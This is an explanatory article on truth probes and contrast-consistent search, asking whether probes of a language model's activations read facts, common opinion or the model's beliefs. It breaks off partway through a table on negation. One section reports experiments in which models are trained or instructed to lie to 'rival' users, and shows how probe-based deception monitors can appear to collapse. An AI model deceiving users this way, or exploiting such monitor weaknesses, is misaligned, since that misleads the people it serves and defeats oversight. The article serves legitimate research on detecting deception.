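# Do truth probes read what is true or what a language model believes?

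## What is a truth probe, and what could it be reading?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal numbers to estimate whether a statement is true. Researchers build one by running hundreds or thousands of statements through the model, recording some of the numbers it computes, and training the classifier to predict from them whether each statement is labeled "true" or "false". The probe receives only these numbers, not the words, so if it sorts new statements correctly, something in the numbers correlates with truth. Much of the interest in these probes comes from the hope that they show what a model believes even when its written answer is wrong or deceptive. But the labels record whether the statements are actually true, and it is an open question how much a classifier trained on them reveals about the model.

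### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the lists. One component, attention, carries information from one position in the text to another. A second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as

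h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the sum of the first two terms. The vector of numbers for one token at one layer is an activation. The main model that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, study has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each activation. "The city of Paris is in France." comes to about eight tokens, so there are some 256 activations to choose from.

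The choice of token is fairly easy. Information in these models passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so anything the model computes about the truth of a whole sentence can appear only at the end. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example "The earth is round". The activation at "The" contains nothing about "round", while the activation at "round" can draw on every word before it.

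Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave a model a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced its activations, one position and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. If a swap pushed the model from answering FALSE towards answering TRUE, that activation mattered to the answer. Swaps had this effect at the city name, at the very end of the prompt, and at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it.

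The choice of layer is less settled. Early layers mostly carry information about wording, and the last ones specialise in producing the next token, so most researchers probe the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues probed every layer and found that the best one depends on the task. Probes for simple statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, although those on early layers failed badly when the statements were negated. The truth of sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" could be read only from much deeper layers.

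### Building and testing the probe

The Paris sentence comes from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", which Marks and Tegmark filled in for cities of more than 500,000 people. Each city has one true sentence and one false one. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true sentences, so that a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Otherwise, a classifier could score well using only the last word.

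Next, the researcher runs each sentence through the model and stores the activation at the full stop, at one chosen layer. Call it x, and give it the label 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. After subtracting the average training activation from every x, the researcher fits the probe. The usual method is logistic regression:

p(true) = σ(w · x), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, and w · x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Fitting means adjusting w in small steps until the true sentences get high values and the false ones get low values. The direction of the finished w in the space of activations is the probe's truth direction.

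Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler alternative, the mass-mean probe. It needs no fitting, only two averages:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p(true) = σ(θ · x)

where μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. Their complaint about logistic regression is that it looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups. If some other feature of the sentences overlaps with truth in activation space, the fitted direction tilts away from that feature. The tilted direction may classify very well without being the one along which truth varies. (For test sentences from the same dataset as the training sentences, they do allow a correction for the overlap, σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means.)

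The last step is to test the probe on sentences that weren't used to fit it. In Poulis and colleagues' city experiment, the probe has 4,096 weights and about 1,100 training sentences. With those numbers, a linear probe can fit practically any labelling, even a random one, so its score on the training data means very little. They hold back 30% of the sentences for testing, but this is still a mild test because every sentence follows the same template. A harder test uses a different dataset. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") and tested them on Spanish vocabulary, where the probes for their two larger models got more than 95% right.

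Many experiments report AUROC instead of the percentage correct. AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one has the higher score. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0 means that every false statement outscores every true one, which takes as much information as a perfect score of 1, since reversing the sign of the scores would turn one result into the other.

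Researchers can also use AUROC to check that a probe is finding structure already in the model rather than creating it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on the resulting model. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements about animals. All four scored 1.0 with the model's real weights, so the model acquired whatever they detect during training.

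### What the early probes found

Much of this work follows the approach of Azaria and Mitchell (2023) in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They assembled 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they drew on tables of reliable data and made false sentences by substituting a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth, they had ChatGPT write well-known facts and their opposites, which two people checked. Their probe was a small neural network, so it had no single truth direction. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the remaining one.

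At the best layer, the probe averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7B. Its accuracy on Llama 2 7B ranged from 69% for statements about elements to 92% for those about cities. Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether the statements were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54% accuracy.

Azaria and Mitchell concluded that the model internally represents whether a statement is accurate, and they wrote freely about what it "believes". They argued that testing the probe on an unseen topic forces it to extract that belief. Such a test rules out cues specific to the training topics, but it doesn't seem to show that the probe reads belief. The labels record the facts on every topic, so a probe that followed the facts would pass as easily as one that followed belief.

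Their comparison with sentence probability is stronger. OPT-6.7b assigns "The Earth is flat" a probability thousands of times higher than "The world is round and rotates", yet the probe scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62. So it was measuring something other than how likely the words are. But the comparison doesn't show whether the probe reads truth or belief, since a model trained on ordinary text could easily have learned that the Earth is round.

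Marks and Tegmark wanted cleaner data and a linear probe. They too tested whether probability could explain their results. They trained probes on non-factual text that ended in a very likely or an unlikely word, and those probes did worse than chance on some datasets, especially those where true sentences tend to be improbable. They concluded that, at sufficient scale, models "linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements".

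Marks and Tegmark begin by asking for a technique that determines whether a model believes a statement, but they end with a finding about truth. Their data link the two, because they used simple, uncontroversial statements that the models very probably get right. Truth and belief coincide on such statements, which keeps the experiment clean but means it can't tell them apart. They acknowledge a related problem, that their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

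The ambiguity between truth and belief has persisted. Bao and colleagues describe an ideal probe as one that shows whether the model believes a text, while Poulis and colleagues define truth as agreement with the dataset's label. Both groups train on sentences from the Marks and Tegmark collection.

### Fact, regularity or belief

A probe that scores well on such data could be reading at least three things. Its score might track whether a statement is true. It can do this only as far as training has left some trace of the facts in the model, because an activation depends only on the text and the model's weights. The score might instead track some other property that accompanies truth in that dataset. Levinstein and Herrmann list about a dozen candidates, including being easy to verify online, being accepted by the scientific community and being commonly believed. Or the score might track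 the model's belief, which here means what the model takes to be true, whether or not it is true and whether or not the model says it.

All three readings predict a high score for "The city of Paris is in France." Their predictions differ for a statement that is false but widely believed, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" (the capital is Canberra). The belief reading's prediction for that statement depends on whether the model believes it.

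| What the probe reads | Score if the model takes Sydney to be the capital | Score if the model takes Canberra to be the capital |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | Low | Low |
| A regularity: "commonly believed" | High | High |
| The model's belief | High | Low |

No single cell of this table can show which reading is right. There are three readings but only two possible scores, so at least two readings predict the same score for any one statement. A high score from the mistaken model, for example, counts against the fact reading but fits both the belief and common-opinion readings. Telling the three apart requires several kinds of conflict cases and an independent way to establish what the model takes to be true. Conflict cases are scarce in ordinary test data because, as Lu (2026) points out in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, whether an answer is correct usually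 agrees with the model's own judgement of it.

The labels can also reflect common opinion. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann single out as not clearly true. Where such labels are wrong, a probe that tracks common belief would score better than one that tracks the truth.

### Why belief is the reading that matters for honesty

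On one common account, honesty is a relation between what a speaker says and believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, explicitly adopts this account. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts. It establishes the belief by asking the model under neutral conditions, without a probe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise defines dishonesty as stating something the system "believes" to be false, and adds that honesty has no workable definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

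Suppose a model tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the model believes this, it has made an honest error that better information would fix. If it believes the capital is Canberra, it is lying. A probe that tracks whether the statement is true gives the same low score in both cases. It would also miss the lie in the unusual case where a model wrongly believes Sydney is the capital and says "Canberra" to mislead someone.

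A probe that reads common opinion has a different weakness, similar to one that *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes for models trained to answer questions. Such a model may learn to give the answers that people would rate as true instead of reporting its own beliefs. Those answers differ from its beliefs where the model knows more than the people checking it, which is also where a probe for belief would be most useful.

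### Decoding information and using it

A good score shows that information about truth can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses that information to produce its answers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats an accurate probe as evidence only of a correlation, and *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models of sentences can encode linguistic properties their task does not require. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output, as Marks and Tegmark also did.

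Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the gap with a man who forecasts share prices by consulting his uncle. The uncle is reliably wrong, so the nephew reverses everything he says and forecasts very well. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle but contradict his opinions, and the uncle still buys shares according to those opinions. A probe could work the same way, because it is fitted to use whatever combination of numbers predicts the labels. It could in principle correctly classify statements that the model gets wrong, and its accuracy on those statements would be evidence that it isn't reading the model's beliefs.

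## Why do truth labels and logical consistency fail to single out belief?

Truth labels record which statements are true, not which ones the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe learns to predict the labels, so it learns truth only to the extent that the labels are correct. Even if they are all correct, a researcher needs a separate reason to think the probe has learned what the model believes.

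Suppose a model judges 900 of 1,000 statements correctly, and imagine two perfect probes. The belief reader always outputs the model's judgement, and the truth reader always outputs whether the statement is true. The table gives their accuracy against truth labels, along with that of a sloppy truth reader that is wrong on a random tenth of the statements.

| Probe | 900 statements the model judges rightly | 100 it judges wrongly | All 1,000 |
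|---|---|---|---|
| Belief reader | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Truth reader | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sloppy truth reader | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the activations held enough information to build either perfect probe, fitting on all 1,000 statements would favour the truth reader, because the belief reader scores ten points lower by matching the model's errors. Any probe that scores above 90% here must contradict the model on some statements, so accuracy beyond that point is evidence against it as a reading of belief. A score of exactly 90% doesn't identify a belief reader either, because the sloppy truth reader gets the same score, so only the probes' answers on the 100 conflict cases can distinguish them.

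A common precaution is to keep only facts the model knows. Every remaining label then matches both the truth and the model's belief, so fitting no longer pushes the probe away from belief. But it doesn't push the probe towards belief either, because the filter removes the statements on which truth and belief differ, and only those could separate a perfect truth probe from a perfect belief probe. Both probes score 100% on the remaining 900 statements, and would on any number of further statements chosen in the same way.

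Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, describe this as a mismatch between the researcher's labels and the model's. For example, a researcher can check a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but the model may never have encountered Bissau and so have no belief about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained probes with a third class, "neither", using statements with invented names, such as the city of "Staakess". Across 16 models, two-class probes often confidently classified such statements as true or false, and the three-class probe did considerably better. The third class helps when a model has no belief, but not when its belief is mistaken, because the true and false labels still come from databases of cities, medicines and word meanings.

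### Properties that share truth's labels

The eleven rival properties that Levinstein and Herrmann list fall into groups by their logical form:

| Form | Their examples of P | Matches the labels if |
|---|---|---|
| True and P | contains no negation; is in the style of Wikipedia; is verifiable; is easy to verify online; is socially acceptable to assert; is commonly believed | every true statement in the data has P |
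| True or P | appears in textbooks; is believed by most Westerners; is ambiguous | no false statement in the data has P |
| P alone | is accepted by the scientific community; is believed by some person X | the true statements, and no others, have P |

A probe for "true and commonly believed" would give an obscure truth a low score, and one for "true or believed by most Westerners" would give a popular falsehood a high score. The training data need not contain either kind of statement. The model's own belief fits the last row of the table, with the model as person X. The labels give no more reason to think a probe reads that belief than to think it reads one of the other candidates.

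The obvious remedy is to add statements on which the candidates disagree. This is easy for negation, because researchers can add negated sentences, although probes still do surprisingly badly on them. It is harder for the other candidates, because researchers have to know the right label. Levinstein and Herrmann give examples whose labels are open to dispute, including "France is hexagonal" and the claim that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment. The statements that people can label safely tend to be verifiable, widely believed and accepted by scientists, so careful labelling builds some of the rival properties into the data.

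Ruling out all the rivals still wouldn't show that a probe reads belief. Like the nephew who reverses his uncle's share tips, a probe is rewarded for accuracy, not for reporting anyone else's view. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from a 2023 paper by Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. The reversed tips carry information but fail the second condition, because the uncle never acts on them. Accuracy against truth labels tests only the first condition, and a probe that read truth flawlessly would even fail the third, because it could never be wrong.

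### A game in which two labels coincide

It is hard to know how closely two properties coincide in ordinary statements. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which two properties coincide exactly. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so no letter consistently stands for 0 or 1.

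The probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Suppose a researcher fits it on ally trials to predict the secret bit. On those trials, the bit is also the answer that the game prescribes, so fitting a probe to predict the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels and produce the same weights. The two properties are aliased, meaning that they have the same label on every training example, so the labels cannot show which one the probe has learned.

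On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the bit. The probe's scores don't depend on what anyone calls it, but its AUROC does, because the name determines which trials count as positive. Exchanging positives and negatives reverses the result of every pairwise comparison and leaves ties, which count as half, unchanged. Therefore

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

and the two must sum to one. Jayabahu checked this for 751 combinations of set-up and layer and found no deviation larger than rounding error. The check tests only the computer code, since the identity follows from the labels.

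This matters for interpreting a probe that collapses. An AUROC near 0 on a deceptive model looks like evidence that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. By the identity, it is equally a near-perfect score for reading the prescribed answer. To find out whether the truth was still there, Jayabahu fitted a second set of probes on ally and rival trials together, where the two labels differ, and tested both sets on the same held-out rival trials. These are some of the results at the final layer:

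| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, probe fitted on ally trials | AUROC, probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward to deceive rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, smaller steps and batches | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
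| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row averages three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.005 for the ally-fitted probe. In every row, a linear probe could still recover the bit perfectly, so the model still encoded the truth despite the drop to 0.006.

The last two models never learned the game. They gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so the answer was false about half the time, and the probes fitted on their ally trials did not reverse. Aliasing allows a probe either to reverse or not. The two Llama runs started from the same model and played the same game, but one probe ranked the rival trials almost backwards and the other ranked them mostly correctly.

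In four reward-trained set-ups, the direction of the probe fitted on both kinds of trial had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59 with that of the old probe. The new probe is therefore not just the old one with its sign flipped, which would give a similarity of −1.

Jayabahu found a related problem with fitting a new probe for every condition. The test used Llama-3.1-8B with 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals and no change to the model's weights. A single probe, fitted on one wording and then frozen, had rival AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. Probes refitted on the ally trials of each wording had rival AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, which on their own might suggest that some wordings changed how the model represents truth. For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so both would have passed an ordinary held-out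 test, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

Frozen directions sometimes do worse than refitted probes. In a version of this game where the model has to work out the bit for itself, directions frozen from the original game scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

Fitting on both ally and rival trials used about 700 examples, while fitting on ally trials alone used roughly 350. Jayabahu didn't compare the two with equal amounts of data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. Fitting on both kinds of trial also requires labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model may not have if it hasn't yet been caught deceiving.

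The more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may simply read a copy of the input. In the version without a stated bit, the model has to compare two quantities under a given rule. The probe for an instructed Gemma-2-9B then stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model in this version deceived reliably. There is also little evidence that the model uses the probe's direction. Adding it to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 rival answers truthful.

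The game separates truth from the prescribed answer, but not from belief. A model that reads the prompt correctly has the right value on every trial, whether with an ally or a rival, so truth and belief coincide. Jayabahu presents the result as one about decodability, not belief. Separating truth from belief in the same way would require statements that the model gets wrong, along with labels for what it believes about them.

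Aliasing can also be partial, and then its extent determines how much data a test needs. Some researchers train deception probes by contrasting honest and deceptive instructions. Jayabahu shows that, with equal numbers of each and only trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, the labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree at the rate

γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

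where each d is how often the model lies under that instruction. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so γ was 1 and no trial could separate the labels. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of honest trials and 68.8% of deceptive ones, which gives about 0.785. To collect 25 conflict cases, a researcher needs about 500 trials when γ is 0.95 and 2,500 when it is 0.99. Fact and belief agree at a rate of 0.9 in the example of 1,000 statements, so 250 statements would be enough there, provided that somebody knows which ones the model gets wrong.

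### Searching for consistency instead of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to find a model's internal "beliefs" or "knowledge" without truth labels, using logic alone. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and they argued that few other features of a model's activations would follow that rule. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that follows it.

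It begins with yes-no questions. Each question produces a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The researcher records an activation for each text and subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the "Yes" members and that of the "No" texts from the "No" members. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the final word. A linear probe then turns each activation into a number p between 0 and 1, as in logistic regression, but training minimises a loss that contains no labels:

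L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

L_CCS = the average of L_consistency + L_confidence over all pairs

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term penalises a pair unless at least one of its probabilities is close to zero. The confidence term has its own trivial solution, which is to give every text a zero, and the consistency term blocks that. Some examples:

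| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same loss, so CCS does not determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure, so the reported accuracy of a CCS probe can never be below 50%.

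On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. One experiment came closer to separating belief from output. A prefix of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues note that a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, and the experiment doesn't establish that the model still knew the answers it had stopped giving.

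All these scores measure agreement with the facts. CCS removes truth labels from training but not from the evaluation.

### What the consistency condition lets through

Truth labels favour the truth reader in the earlier example, but CCS scores the two perfect probes equally. Suppose we pair each of the 1,000 statements with its negation. The truth reader gives 1 to the true member of each pair and 0 to the false one. The belief reader gives 1 to the member the model accepts and 0 to the other. Both probes have a CCS loss of zero on every pair, including the 100 where they contradict each other.

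The CCS loss can penalise a probe for reporting a model's beliefs accurately. If a model accepted both a statement and its negation, a probe that reported this as (1, 1) would have a loss of 2, the largest possible. If the model gave the statement a probability of 60% and its negation 40%, reporting (0.6, 0.4) would give a loss of 0.16, while reporting (0.99, 0.01) would give only 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude from the second case that CCS could at best show which statements a model believes, not how strongly it believes them.

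They also give a short proof that consistency cannot isolate truth. For any proposition A, the probabilities of A and not-A sum to one. Let A be "x is true and has property P". Its negation is "x is false or lacks P", so

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

whatever P is. "True and commonly believed" therefore obeys the same law as "true", and so does "true or commonly believed".

The proof requires a probe that treats the two members of a pair differently. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" in both would give 0 to an obscure truth and 0 to its negation, so the pair would have a consistency loss of 1. But if most people hold a definite view on every question, "most people believe this" is true of exactly one member of each pair, so it passes the consistency test just as truth does.

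Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more general result. Take any way of sorting questions into two groups, however arbitrary, and let h(q) be 0 or 1 accordingly. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Then

L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

L_confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The probe achieves the best possible loss and reproduces the arbitrary sorting. A second theorem uses a version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically. It shows that for any CCS probe and any set of classifications, there is a probe with the same loss that produces those classifications. The theorems prove only that such probes exist. Experiments are needed to show whether a linear probe can express them and whether training will find them.

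Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, with simple factual sentences and their negations as contrast pairs. The probes reached very low losses, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, their average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. They had learned to detect the word "not", which is a perfectly consistent way to split every pair. Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this and did not. (The pairs differed from most of those that Burns and colleagues used, which were longer texts built from templates, so this was not an exact replication.)

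Farquhar and colleagues asked the model Chinchilla-70B whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added a distracting word to the end of each prompt, "Banana" for a random half and "Shed" for the rest. CCS classified the reviews well without these words, but its accuracy fell to chance when they were added. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with 100% accuracy.

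The same thing happened with a more realistic distraction. When the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third version, examples in the prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, always giving the wrong answer when a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for new company texts, while doing well on other topics.

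The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, which had been trained to follow instructions, and became clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that the probes may not have represented Alice's opinion itself. In the version where she stated it explicitly, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one she had used.

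Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent. Their comparison with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most without using consistency, supports this. When they applied PCA to the differences between the members of each pair, it agreed with CCS more often than the accuracy of the two methods would predict. In the original experiments, a PCA version also performed similarly to CCS, averaging 70.1% accuracy against 71.2%.

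The algebra suggests why. For a given direction, let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two members along it. Once the averages are zero, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) show in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*,

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the members of a pair lie far from the middle, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when they lie on opposite sides, which corresponds to consistency. A direction that strongly separates the members of each pair will therefore tend to do well on the CCS loss, whatever it represents.

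### Repairs

Laurito and colleagues suggest that "Banana" can mislead the method because models also represent combinations of features, such as a "positive" label followed by "Banana". Both members of a pair end in the same random word, so comparing them should cancel out the word itself. But the combination of label and word differs between the two members, and that difference is not the same for banana and shed prompts.

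Their repair averages the two activations in each pair. Because one member is true and the other false, averaging should cancel the truth signal. The repair then groups the averages into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If the clusters correspond to banana and shed prompts, the word is constant within each cluster and no longer interferes with the probe. On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 with random words and from 0.56 to 0.77 with Alice's explicit opinion. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 0.94 and 0.85 in the same two settings.

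Laurito and colleagues also found the original problem somewhat milder than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Alice's opinion reduced most ordinary CCS probes on Mistral-7B to chance accuracy, but only a few tracked her opinion. They did not replicate the result of the experiment with her anti-capitalism on any of the three models they tried.

The repair did not stop CCS's score from depending on the character introduced in the prompt. On a set of true and false claims that included common misconceptions, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt introduced a careful Professor Smith. With the repair, it scored 0.65 and 0.76. Laurito and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in later methods. A model that predicts text from the internet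 benefits from representing the beliefs of many groups and individuals. Those beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own, so adding more laws of logic to the loss would not exclude them.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recasts the CCS search as an eigenvalue problem. Solving this directly should remove the dependence on random starting weights, but the solution is still a direction defined by a certain pattern of variation, without reference to belief. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) adds measures of whether a CCS probe stays coherent when statements change polarity, with the stated purpose of evaluating probes rather than improving them.

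Later work on eliciting answers without labels has met the same obstacle. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test its method was bound to fail. The model was told only to judge which of two poems was better, but the hidden rule was that the better poem is the one that mentions the sun. Without labels, nothing could direct the model to that rule instead of its ordinary idea of a good poem. A model's own belief would be just as hard to reach wherever some other feature is more prominent.

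Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets make unsupervised methods look better than they are. Those datasets often contain no feature more prominent than truth, equal numbers of true and false answers, and only questions to which the model can give a well-defined answer. On datasets that lacked one of these advantages, no technique performed reliably well. Combining unsupervised training with labels for easy questions only partly restored performance. Those labels also make it hard to distinguish belief from truth, because a model gets most easy questions right.

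## Why do truth probes fail on negated statements?

Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its truth, so researchers can turn any labelled dataset into a second one with the opposite labels. This makes negation an easy way to test whether a probe has learned to detect truth or only something that correlates with truth in its training data. A probe that reads truth should give "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" a low score, and so should a probe that reads belief, provided the model believes that the earth orbits the sun and takes the "not" into account.

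### Worse than guessing

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probe for LLaMA 30b, a model with 60 layers, and trained it on activations from layers 52, 56 and 60. They then tested it on negated statements from two of the original datasets, scientific facts and companies. In the first round, the probe trained only on affirmative statements about other topics. In the second, they added the affirmative statements on the test topic, so that the probe had already seen "The earth orbits the sun" with its label, and also negated statements on the other topic. They kept the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer. These are the accuracies:

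| Layer | Facts | Negated facts, round 1 | Negated facts, round 2 | Companies | Negated companies, round 1 | Negated companies, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 | 0.722 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.596 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 0.5. Five of the six scores in round 1 are lower.

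To get an accuracy well below 0.5 on negated statements, a probe has to sort them by something negatively correlated with their truth. If the unfamiliar sentences had only turned the probe's output into noise, its accuracy would have been about 0.5. It would also have been about 0.5 if the word "not" had lowered every output so much that the probe called all the negated statements false, because about half of them are false.

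A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each negated statement the same score as the affirmative original, so its accuracy would fall from about 0.82 to about 0.18. The observed accuracies of 0.37 to 0.41 lie between 0.18 and chance, so the probes seem to have partly ignored the negation. Their tendency to score true negated statements as false, and false ones as true, may be stronger than these accuracies suggest, because any general shift in the scores of negated statements would pull accuracy towards 0.5.

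Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in data that is even slightly more general. They didn't identify the feature.

### A direction that flips with polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions are at work. They collected true and false statements on six topics, including the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and negated all of them. They recorded the activations of the instruction-trained LLaMA3-8B at the final full stop in layer 12, and approximated each one as

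a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation over the statement's dataset, with affirmative and negated statements in separate datasets. τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but it points towards the false ones when they are negated. Bürger and colleagues found both directions by least squares, which picks the t_G and t_P that bring the formula closest to the recorded activations.

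They then tested each direction on a topic they had left out of the fitting. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements well. The polarity-sensitive direction classified affirmative statements well but misclassified almost every negated one.

A small example shows how a probe mixes the two. Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2. Once μ is subtracted, each activation has coordinates τ along t_G and 2τp along t_P. The scores below come from mass-mean probes, which use the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

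| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score, trained on the first two | Score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan. | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France. | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |
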